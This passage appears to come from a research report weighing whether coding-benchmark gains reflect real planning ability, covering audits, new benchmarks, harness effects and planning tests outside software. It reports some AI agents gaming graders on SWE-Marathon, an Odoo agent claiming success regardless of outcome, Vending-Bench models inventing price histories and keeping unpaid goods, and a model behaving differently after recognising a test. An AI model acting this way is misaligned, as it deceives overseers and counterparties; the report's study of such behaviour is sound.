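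Jain's figures suggest that copying matters more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at their highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open environment and by 6.0 points in the restricted one. About 60% of the apparent gain disappeared, though some of the loss could come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

Neither result settles whether planning improved. The part of a gain that disappears was poor evidence of planning, so its loss doesn't show that planning stayed the same. The same round of training could teach a model both to plan better and to copy more. The part that remains is better evidence of coding ability, but it could come from knowledge of programming or more accurate editing. These audits therefore support the benchmark-only hypothesis for part of the gain and leave the general-agent and common-cause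 hypotheses open for the rest.

### Audit trails

Outsiders can rarely repeat these calculations, because developers seldom publish which tasks they consider faulty or memorised. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and wrote that the model still led Opus 4.6 when tasks that showed signs of memorisation were excluded. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that the announcement did not identify those tasks.

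Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. He also points out that OpenAI announced the results of its audits without releasing its verdict on each task.

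Terminal-Bench already has part of such a system. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes reports on individual tasks that give the type of fault, the evidence for it and, where possible, a proposed repair. The maintainers reviewed the repairs and included those they accepted in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The version matters when comparing scores. With the repairs and about four times as long to work, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 68.3% to 75.3%.

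Publishing the trajectories too would help answer questions about planning, because they show how an agent worked as well as whether it passed. Dan and colleagues released 5,778 trajectories from three models in three harnesses. Among runs of similar length in the same harness and programming language, those in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had about twice the odds of success. The final test may not have caused the success, since an agent may be more likely to reach that stage on an easier task. But the result still provides evidence about checking, one of the five parts of planning, which a pass rate doesn't measure.

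## New tasks, private code and changed harnesses

Auditors look for suspect passes on a benchmark that developers already know. Researchers can also change the test by giving the model newly written tasks, code it can't have seen, or different tools. A model whose score depends heavily on benchmark-specific tuning should then lose more points than its rivals. Nearly all of these tests still involve programming, so they mainly test the benchmark-only hypothesis. A model could do well on all of them without being any better at planning work outside programming, such as a kettle launch.

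### Comparing falls

When a model moves from an old benchmark to a new one, its fall in points has two parts:

fall = h + t.

Here h is the number of points a model loses because the new tasks are harder, and t is the number of points in its old score that came from tuning and don't carry over. Suppose model A falls from 60% to 45% and model B from 58% to 30%. Neither fall alone shows how much was due to tuning, since the new tasks might be hard enough to lower any model's score by 15 points. But if h is the same for both models, it cancels when we subtract A's 15-point fall from B's 28-point fall, so B's old score included 13 more points from tuning than A's did.

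The weak point is the assumption that harder tasks lower every model's score by the same amount. If most current models can do most of the old tasks, a strong model and a mediocre one will have similar scores on them. Their scores will differ more on harder tasks, even if nobody tuned either model for the benchmark.

### FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has published scores for eight models on two versions of its benchmark FrontierCode. The benchmark tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026) that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and marked some of their criteria as blocking. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Cognition keeps the tasks private, but many build on changes that are public in the projects' repositories.

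According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the new version has 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 67% more files. The table gives each model's 1.1 and 2.0 scores. The last column gives the 2.0 score predicted from the 1.1 score, using a straight line fitted to every model except SWE-2, which is Cognition's own.

| Model | 1.1 | 2.0 | Fall in points | Expected 2.0 score |
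|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 | 45.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 | 42.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 | 33.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 | 27.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 | 27.1% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 | 25.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 | 17.7% |

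The falls alone make it look as if six of the eight developers had tuned heavily for the old version. But the line,

2.0 score ≈ 2.61 × (1.1 score) − 96.8,

comes within 1.6 points of all seven models used to fit it. Each point of difference on version 1.1 corresponds to about 2.6 points on version 2.0. The simplest explanation is that the old tasks squeezed together models of quite different ability. Tuning could produce the same pattern, but only if it had raised the old scores of weaker models by steadily larger amounts. That would be a surprisingly neat relationship across seven developers, though seven models are too few to rule it out.

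Adding more criteria would not by itself have separated the models this much. This can be checked roughly by assuming that each score is the chance of meeting every blocking criterion and that the extra criteria were like the old ones. Claude Opus 5.5 would then score 0.546 to the power of 1.43, or 42%, and Muse Wonder would score 34%. The gap would stay at about 8 points, but it grew to 21. The new criteria must therefore include some that are especially hard for weaker models.

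According to Cognition, version 2.0 puts more weight on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, a bug reported in one place may also exist in another. The username bug could work this way, because Django has the faulty rule in two places and an agent might fix only one. Looking for the second is part of planning and checking a job, so these falls may reflect real differences in how well models plan and check their work.

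SWE-2 is the exception, since it scored about 10 points less on version 2.0 than the line predicts. Cognition could have trained the model on similar tasks or chosen among checkpoints by their FrontierCode scores, but nothing it has published shows that it did, and it published this unfavourable result itself. The discrepancy is smaller when version 1.1 scores are predicted from version 2.0 scores. SWE-2 would then be expected to score about 46.3% on version 1.1, and it scored 3.7 points more. Luck over five runs of 100 tasks could account for about 2 points, and Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which favours lucky results.

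Ownership of a benchmark also matters because the owner chooses the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an independent version of the benchmark that uses the same 132 tasks and criteria but a different AI judge. This guards against errors in Cognition's runs, but not against a selection of tasks that happens to suit some models.

### Tests built to resist prior exposure

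Several other recent benchmarks use new tasks, private code or unusually large projects to make remembered solutions less useful.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source | Grading | Recent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | Written from scratch for 91 public repositories | Hand-written programs that check behaviour | 67% to 75% for four models released in September 2026 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Large software projects to build or rebuild | Hidden tests, speed limits, comparison with existing programs | All 13 configurations below 30% |
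| SWE Atlas | 284 | New tasks on 18 public repositories | Tests and expert checklists | Best 43.5% |
| Real-SWE | 10 | Private code licensed from companies | Checks of stated or discoverable behaviour | Best 38.8% |

The changes that DeepSWE's tasks ask for were never merged into the original projects, so no published fix exists. Epoch AI notes that agents also work without internet access and that each configuration attempts the full set four times. Scores are already high, however. Artificial Analysis added DeepSWE to its coding index in June 2026, but replaced it with FrontierCode 1.1 in October and moved to FrontierCode 2.0 in November.

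*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the size of its tasks than on their novelty. The researchers estimate that the tasks would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing servers, in another programming language and pass about 3,600 tests. The researchers cite a public project that attempts the same thing, and 14 of the 20 tasks allow internet access, so prior exposure is still possible. In 10.2% of runs, the agent submitted work designed to get around the grader, but the benchmark's defences caught every case the researchers identified.

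The researchers attributed 526 failures to the agent, and 99.6% of these showed signs of weak validation. This suggests that better testing might have exposed the fault before submission. These runs came before the newest models, and the experiment at Surge AI shows that training can improve results on this benchmark.

*SWE Atlas* tests whether agents can do more than produce a working fix. When an agent writes tests, they must pass on the working code and fail when the grader disables the relevant part of it. In refactoring tasks, models would pass 60% to 80% of the time if only the project's tests counted, but they must also remove obsolete code and finish the reorganisation, which lowers the pass rate by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's harness Codex, passed 43.5% of attempts overall but solved only 29.2% of tasks in all three attempts.

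### How far to trust ten private tasks

Real-SWE has the strongest protection against remembered solutions. Its tasks use working code that Specific Labs licensed from real businesses (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). One task is to repair a billing system that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, others use an outside tax service, and exempt customers pay no tax. The agent must also report each settled sale to the tax service. It has to work out how these rules interact, as it would with the dates and budget of the kettle launch, but here it can test its answer against copies of the services.

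Four of the eight models also had DeepSWE scores at their launch, which Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, collected.

| Model | DeepSWE | Real-SWE | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 38.8% | 28.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 33.8% | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | 31.2% | 42.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | 23.8% | 51.6 |

The model with the lowest DeepSWE score did best on private code, and the one with the highest did worst. One would expect this reversal if Meta had tuned Muse Spark for DeepSWE or similar tasks. The FrontierCode falls could come simply from harder tasks widening the gaps between models, but that wouldn't change the models' order, so it can't explain the reversal.

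However, the Real-SWE scores are very imprecise. Each model made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, and repeated attempts at one task tend to turn out alike. If a benchmark has k tasks and m attempts at each, the standard error of a score p is given by

SE² = [p(1 − p) / k] × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m,

where r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. For Fable 5.1's score of 38.8%, the standard error is 5.4 points if r is 0 and 15.4 points if r is 1. At r = 0.5 it is 11.6 points, so Fable's success rate on a large collection of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%. With the same r, the standard error would be about 8 points for a SWE-Marathon score near 30% and about 3 points for a DeepSWE score near 75%.

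Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all of them faced the same tasks. But solving one extra task in all eight attempts adds 10 points, so the 15-point gap between Fable and Muse Spark could come from two tasks. The harnesses also differed, since Specific Labs ran most models in their developers' own harnesses, while DeepSWE's public leaderboard uses mini-SWE-agent. The table is a good reason to test Muse Spark on more private code, but it isn't enough to show that Meta tuned for the benchmark.

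### Coding benchmarks that demand different work

A model may also score lower on one benchmark than on another because the two test different skills. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) compared 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks. They ran six combinations of model and harness on each task, which produced 14,922 trajectories.

They described each task by three properties of its gold patch. Spread measures how widely the change reaches across the repository's folders. Novelty is added lines as a share of all added and deleted lines, so a patch that only adds code scores 1, and the username fix, which replaces two lines, scores 0.5. Centrality combines four measures of the code that the patch modifies: how many other modules depend on it, how many it depends on, how often programmers have recently changed it, and how large and complex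 it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three properties. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym differed on all three, even though both consist mostly of bug fixes. Several researchers have trained models on SWE-Gym and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, so their tests covered somewhat different work from the training. The three benchmarks of new features also differed from one another, partly because their creators built them differently. In FeatureBench, the agent has to restore working code that was deleted, while FeatBench uses only changes to existing functions.

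All six combinations tended to succeed on changes with lower spread and centrality. A model that learned mostly from small, local fixes could therefore score much lower on a benchmark of wide-reaching changes than on one of local fixes, even if it was never tuned to a particular test, because the two benchmarks may require different abilities.

Shayanfar and colleagues don't claim to explain why training on one benchmark fails to help on another. Task properties were only modestly associated with success, all the tasks were in Python, and more than half came from one benchmark. Their measures also describe the finished change rather than the planning behind it, and a one-line patch may follow a long investigation.

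### The harness as a source of error

Changing the harness is another way to test a model outside the conditions it may have been trained in, but it is also a common source of misleading comparisons. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares scores in Terminus-2, a simple command-line harness, with scores in Codex and the scores developers reported.

| Model | Developer's figure | Terminus-2 | Codex |
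|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | 51.4% | Not tested |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 in Terminus-2. OpenAI makes both Codex and the GPT models, so it may have trained the models with Codex's tools, leaving them dependent on those tools. Codex may also just be a better harness. Running the Claude models in Codex would help separate these explanations, because a better harness should improve their scores too.

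Results on how much harnesses matter vary widely. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines public SWE-bench entries and finds that scores had a median range of 15.6 points for the same model in different harnesses and 12.0 points for different models in the same harness. But repeat entries with the same named model and harness differed by a median of 5.4 points. One such combination solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks in three entries, presumably because its harness had changed between them.

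Controlled tests of recent models, such as Liu and Han's, tend to find that the harness has a smaller effect on scores. When Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on the revised SWE-Bench Pro, the harness mainly changed how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) the models used. Kimi K3 used twice as many per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another harness, Pi.

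The effect also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how well model rankings agree across harnesses, where 1 means full agreement. The estimates range from 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for one on reproducing research results, though the lower figure could plausibly be as high as 0.58. Some apparent harness effects are noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points on 15 customer-service tasks, but rerunning Claude Sonnet with identical settings moved its score by 13 points.

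The harness can change how an agent appears to plan even when scores are similar. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. The typical failure depended more on the harness than on the model: faulty reasoning in Goose, weak checking or too many turns in OpenHands, and idling until time ran out in OpenCode. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), letting agents act by writing Python code cut the number of steps by 41.6% with similar success rates. Fewer steps can therefore suggest better planning only when the harness stays the same.

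### Scores published without their settings

Developers often publish scores with too little information to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Marie found that the comparison tables for several September 2026 releases combined companies' own runs with figures from leaderboards and competitors' announcements. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Both scores were more than 20 points higher in Meta's table, so most of the change must come from the set-up. Comparing Anthropic's score for one model with Meta's score for the other would therefore mainly measure the difference in set-up.

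Leaderboards can also rank models without recording the harness used. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists Meta's Muse Wonder first, with a score of 79.0% reported by Meta, and gives the harness as "not recorded". The same model scored 24.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, far behind Claude Opus 5.5. Without the settings, readers can't tell how much of its DeepSWE score depended on the harness.

### Renamed tools and rewritten requests

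Researchers can isolate the effect of familiarity by keeping the task the same and changing only superficial details. Chen and colleagues did this by disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. One model's score fell about 5 points more than another's on the full benchmark, so that model probably relied more on familiar code.

Renaming the tools tests whether a model has learned a procedure or only a set of commands. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), models trained by supervised fine-tuning tended to keep calling a tool by its old name, even though the instructions gave the new one. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes switched correctly, but when they failed, they also called the old tool. An agent can fail this way even if its plan is sound. Liu and Han cite a loss of up to 29 points for models moved to an unfamiliar harness, which may have a similar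 cause. The Surge AI coding model, however, improved in two harnesses that its training had not used.

Habits picked up during a session can do the same damage. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents used a tool successfully, then researchers changed one detail of how it worked without telling them. Out-of-date experience cut the agents' success rate to 23%, far below that of agents with no experience. Some services accept the old form of a request and ignore the parts they no longer recognise, so the agent sees no error. The experiment concerns memory rather than training, but it shows why repeated success can make an agent worse at noticing change.

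Training on varied tools might prevent this, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with a small model, Qwen3-4B, on airline customer service. On tasks generated in the same way as the training data, supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning by 39.6 points. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, which involve the same kind of work, it scored 9.7 points lower than reinforcement learning. Choosing a training method by the first test would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for the second.

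Removing details from a request can test another part of planning, which is knowing when to ask for clarification. *Buildrix* (2026) describes the Ambig-SWE benchmark, which removes key details from the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and lets the agent question a simulated user. Shayanfar and colleagues cite experiments of this kind in which both the missing information and the chance to ask about it affected how many tasks agents solved. Standard SWE-bench tasks give the agent nobody to ask, so practice on them can't teach it when to stop and ask what the user wants.

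## Planning tests outside software

Measuring how well leading models plan outside programming takes two kinds of test, because an agent can make a sound plan and then carry it out badly. Planning puzzles measure the quality of the plan itself, while customer-service tests and simulated businesses measure what the agent has achieved by the end. Neither kind shows where a model's planning ability came from, but if the best coding models planned badly outside software, there would be little transfer from coding to explain.

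### Puzzles with an exact check

A classical planning puzzle lists the objects in a small world, the facts that hold at the start, the available actions and the goal. In a delivery puzzle, a package has to get from Paris to London. The action "drive" requires the truck to be in the first city and a road to connect the two cities, and it leaves the truck in the second city. A plan is a list of actions, here loading the package, driving to London and unloading. A program called a validator then checks that the rules allow each action at that point in the plan and that the goal holds at the end, and a plan that breaks a rule scores zero even if it reads well.

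*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new puzzles, 45 in each of eight families from the International Planning Competition, a contest for specialised planning programs. The models had no tools, so they could not write and run a search program. In the paper's latest version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 puzzles. Scorpion Maidu, a program that won one of the competition's tracks in 2023, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per puzzle. Several newer generations of models have come out since and would probably do better.

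This ability is recent. GPT-3.5 solved none of the puzzles, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from training on problems that require reasoning. If so, the improvement fits the common-cause hypothesis, because that training covers much more than code.

Some of the plans are very long, such as a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found for a puzzle about lifts. If mistakes were independent, a model would need a 99.96% chance of getting each step right to have an even chance of writing such a plan, though many of the steps in these puzzles repeat a pattern. Results also vary a lot between puzzle families. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 puzzles about making and serving sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the 45 puzzles about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

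The puzzles aren't about software, but their notation looks a lot like a programming language, so coding practice could help a model read them without improving its planning. They also leave out time and money, so a puzzle could include the rule that the safety mark comes before the kettle boxes, but not the factory's eight weeks' notice or a choice between sea and air freight.

### The same puzzles in disguise

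To find out how much the models rely on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. An instruction to drive a truck from Paris to London becomes four meaningless codes, but the rules stay the same and the solutions differ only in the names. A planning program solves exactly as many puzzles as before.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
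|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

The losses measure how much each model depended on the names, but a model can depend on them in several ways. It may remember a strategy for a well-known puzzle, such as putting every block on the table before building a tower. It may use everyday knowledge, for example that a truck that has left Paris is no longer there. Or it may plan just as well as before but mix up the random strings, which is a failure of execution. The models are unlikely to have relied on remembered solutions, because the puzzles were new.

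Gemini's written reasoning gives some evidence about the first possibility. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified the disguised puzzle in four of the eight families and never did in the other four. If its success depended largely on recalled strategies, the disguise should have hurt it more in the families it didn't recognise. Instead, it solved 7 fewer puzzles in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the families it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Its planning seems fairly independent of the names, although it needed much more written reasoning without them and sometimes reached its limit.

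Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the facts in block-stacking puzzles. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every name was new. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or that the rules did not allow at that point. This suggests that some of the drop comes from the model losing track of what each symbol permits, which matters for planning in the broad sense even if the overall strategy is sound.

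Relying on the usual meaning of words is mostly sensible when planning a kettle launch, because a factory in the plan behaves much like other factories. It is risky when something with a familiar name follows an unusual rule, or when a name suggests something that the records contradict.

### A coding agent in a business system

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a case study of this sort of work, set in a fictional company built in Odoo, a program businesses use to manage sales, stock, purchasing, manufacturing and staff. The agent had very little documentation and only a command line, through which it wrote and ran code. The models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both well behind today's best.

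In one task, one customer needs 40 office chairs within 7 days for at most $12,000, and another customer needs 30 within 10 days for at most $9,000. The agent has to divide the existing stock between them and have the rest manufactured. It must keep the profit margin at 25% or more without raising the list price, and spend as little as possible. It also has to enter the result in Odoo as confirmed orders, so it needs both a workable plan and code that enters the plan correctly.

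On ten easy tasks, such as entering an order for one or two customers and choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80% on the checks. When the researchers added more decisions and constraints, it first produced workable plans that cost too much, and then plans that broke the constraints. Ivanov and colleagues describe four characteristic failures:

- The agent understood a rule but wrote code that did not apply it. Told to buy only from American suppliers, it selected those with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the system recorded each supplier's country.
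- It acted on an invented fact. Asked to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage, it decided that they must be in a fridge, searched for a location called "Fridge", found nothing and concluded that someone had already discarded them.
- It dropped a rule. It scheduled an employee's holiday in separate pieces although the policy required consecutive days.
- It almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded.

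The researchers think the agent is weak at translating between business rules and code, and they blame this partly on feedback. If the agent misspells a field name, Odoo returns an error and the agent fixes it, but if it buys from the wrong country, Odoo accepts the order. Coding practice provides plenty of error messages, and may teach a model that a program is correct if it runs without errors.

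Coding practice could make planning worse in this way, but the study can't confirm it because it has no comparison model with less coding practice. The supplier example fits the diagnosis well. The other failures look more like ordinary weaknesses in tracking facts and requirements and in checking the result, which can also occur in tasks without code. The training in Surge AI's coding experiment improved both tracking and checking, so similar training might help.

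The two models also failed differently. GPT-5's business plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in the commands it used to enter them and scored lower on every measure. A benchmark that gave only the final score would have made GPT-5 look like the worse planner.

### Scheduling purchases and production

Two of the researchers then built ERP-Bench, a much larger test on the same software (Rana and Ivanov, 2026, *Anchor*). Its 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks are based on interviews with ten people who work with such systems. The tasks resemble the kettle launch. The agent has customers with deadlines, some stock, suppliers with different prices and delivery times, and machines with limited capacity, and it usually has to meet every order at the lowest cost.

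For each task, a program for solving scheduling problems finds the best possible result. The researchers generate the instructions, the company's records and the checks from the same specification, so the checks can't require anything the task leaves out. Auditors often found this fault in coding benchmarks. Any final state that meets the constraints at the lowest possible cost gets full marks, however the agent reached it.

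In 15,000 attempts, agents using leading models from spring 2026 met all the constraints 25.9% of the time and found the best solution 17.4% of the time. When they did meet the constraints, their solutions were usually close to the best, averaging 93.4 out of 100 on cost and similar goals. The agents were therefore better at weighing costs than at meeting every constraint.

The tasks are difficult partly because many things can go wrong. An easy task has about 56 checks on average and a hard one about 123. If an agent passed each check 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all of them in 57% of easy tasks and 29% of hard ones.

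The averages also include weak results from agents that had to use Odoo by clicking on the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five attempts when it could write code, 44.3% in a web browser, and 38.3% when it worked from screenshots. Writing code cost $5.37 per task, compared with $76.88 in the browser. Rana and Ivanov caution that the three set-ups differ in more than the form of the actions.

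This is good evidence that an agent can use coding skill for work outside software, but much weaker evidence that coding practice improves planning, because the same model did the planning in all three set-ups. Even with code, agents of all the models together solved 70.5% of easy tasks and 22.3% of hard ones at least once in five attempts, and a real launch allows only one attempt.

Travel planning, as in DeepSeek's invented trip from Hangzhou, poses similar problems.

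### Customer service, a simulated shop and office work

Other tests depend less on making a plan than on carrying it out while other people make demands. In one airline task from τ-bench, a customer wants to change a booking to a different destination. The agent has to ask for the details, look up the rules on fees and cabin classes, and make only the changes the policy allows.

Scores on the telecom tasks in τ²-bench are now so high that they leave little room to measure improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 maintained its predecessor's strong result on these tasks, scoring 96%, while its rating for office work rose substantially. Rana and Ivanov report that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, because refusing a request is often correct and leaves the database unchanged. Such an agent scores zero on every task in ERP-Bench.

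Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer and harder test. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and a trusted supplier may go out of business. One run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the money in the bank at the end. The agent has to rely on suppliers' promises, and a bad order may take weeks to show up in the accounts.

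Three models have results on both the Vending-Bench business test and FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's test of whether maintainers would accept an agent's code. The Vending-Bench results for Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | $9,235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | $15,515 |
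| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | $10,537 |

Of the three models, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at coding and earned the least in the simulated business. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but these results make it unlikely that success in the business depends mainly on coding skill.

Planning isn't the only thing that decides the result. Andon Labs found that the best models kept using their tools steadily all year and got good prices from suppliers, so negotiation matters a lot too. Some models saved money dishonestly, which a company would not want from an agent running a product launch. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to put pressure on suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for.

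Recognising the test can also lower a model's score. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, says that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper, suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. But its low rank probably reflects its caution in a test more than its ability to plan.

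For office work, the most widely used comparison is GDPval-AA, in which models prepare presentations, analyses and similar documents with tools for running code and browsing the web. Judges compare two models' work, and the results produce ratings like those in chess. If one model's rating is d points higher, the usual formula for the chance that a judge prefers its work is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

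Kimi K2.6's rating of 1,520 was 211 points above the previous version's, so judges would prefer its work about 77% of the time. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points and Kimi K3 had 1,668 on a newer version of the test in July 2026. At those ratings, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. But the ranking depends on the task even within office work, as Kimi K3 had the highest score of any model, 53%, on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated work across business software.

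Even the document that people prefer may not be good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work in November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Coding models and their general siblings

Some developers release a coding version of a general model, and comparing the two could help test whether coding practice improves planning. If it does, GPT-5 Codex should beat GPT-5 at customer service or office work, and Kimi Code and Qwen Coder should beat the general Kimi and Qwen models. A fair comparison needs results for both models on the same test outside software, with the same harness and reasoning setting. Very few published pairs seem to meet this condition, because developers and testers mostly run the coding versions on coding benchmarks.

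The closest comparison uses the Agentic Index from Artificial Analysis, which measures how well models solve problems in several steps with tools. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* gives a score of 68 for both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Codex, each at high reasoning. But the index combines several tests, some of which involve software, so the coding version's score would be the same if it had gained 5 points on technical tasks and lost 5 on an equal number of others.

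The telecom tasks would also limit a comparison between Kimi K2.6 and the later Kimi K2.7 Code. K2.6 already scores 96% on them, so the coding model could gain at most 4 points, although the tasks could still show a drop. Office work would be a better choice because scores have much more room to rise.

Successive general models from one developer are a weaker substitute because a new release changes almost everything, but they have matching scores. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) provides the figures for coding and general intelligence.

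| Model | Compared with | Test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | GPT-5 | Agentic Index (partly software) | 0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding Agent Index | +2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Intelligence Index (mixed subjects) | 0 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Vending-Bench 2 | +$5,895 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Vending-Bench 2 | −$1,947 |

GPT-6 Astra improved by 2 points at coding and not at all on the broad index, but earned 61% more in the simulated business. The small coding improvement is unlikely to have caused the increase in earnings. Claude Opus 5.5's lower earnings could be due to chance, as Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 on either side of the older model's average.

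Even a perfectly matched pair would differ in more than coding data. The coding version may have a different style of reasoning, different standing instructions and training with one company's tools. The developer may also have started from a different checkpoint and chosen the final one by its coding scores. The general model, GPT-5, also had plenty of coding practice, so the comparison would show only the effect of adding more, which could be small even if the earlier practice had helped a lot. The experiments that change only the training tasks avoid most of these problems.

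### Steering a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) goes about as far from software as any test of language models so far. Each model controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, making a winning chess move, carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

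The models worked in coding-agent harnesses. For each task, a model had five practice episodes in different scenes and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each one with only those files. Its score therefore depends on how well it learns from failed attempts and records what it learned, as well as on how well it controls the robot.

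| Model | Successful episodes out of 100 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano, at adding numbers on an abacus, and at fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. Those three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking packages aside. But across 90 episodes, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Putting a dish in a rack takes little planning, so these failures probably come from difficulty handling objects.

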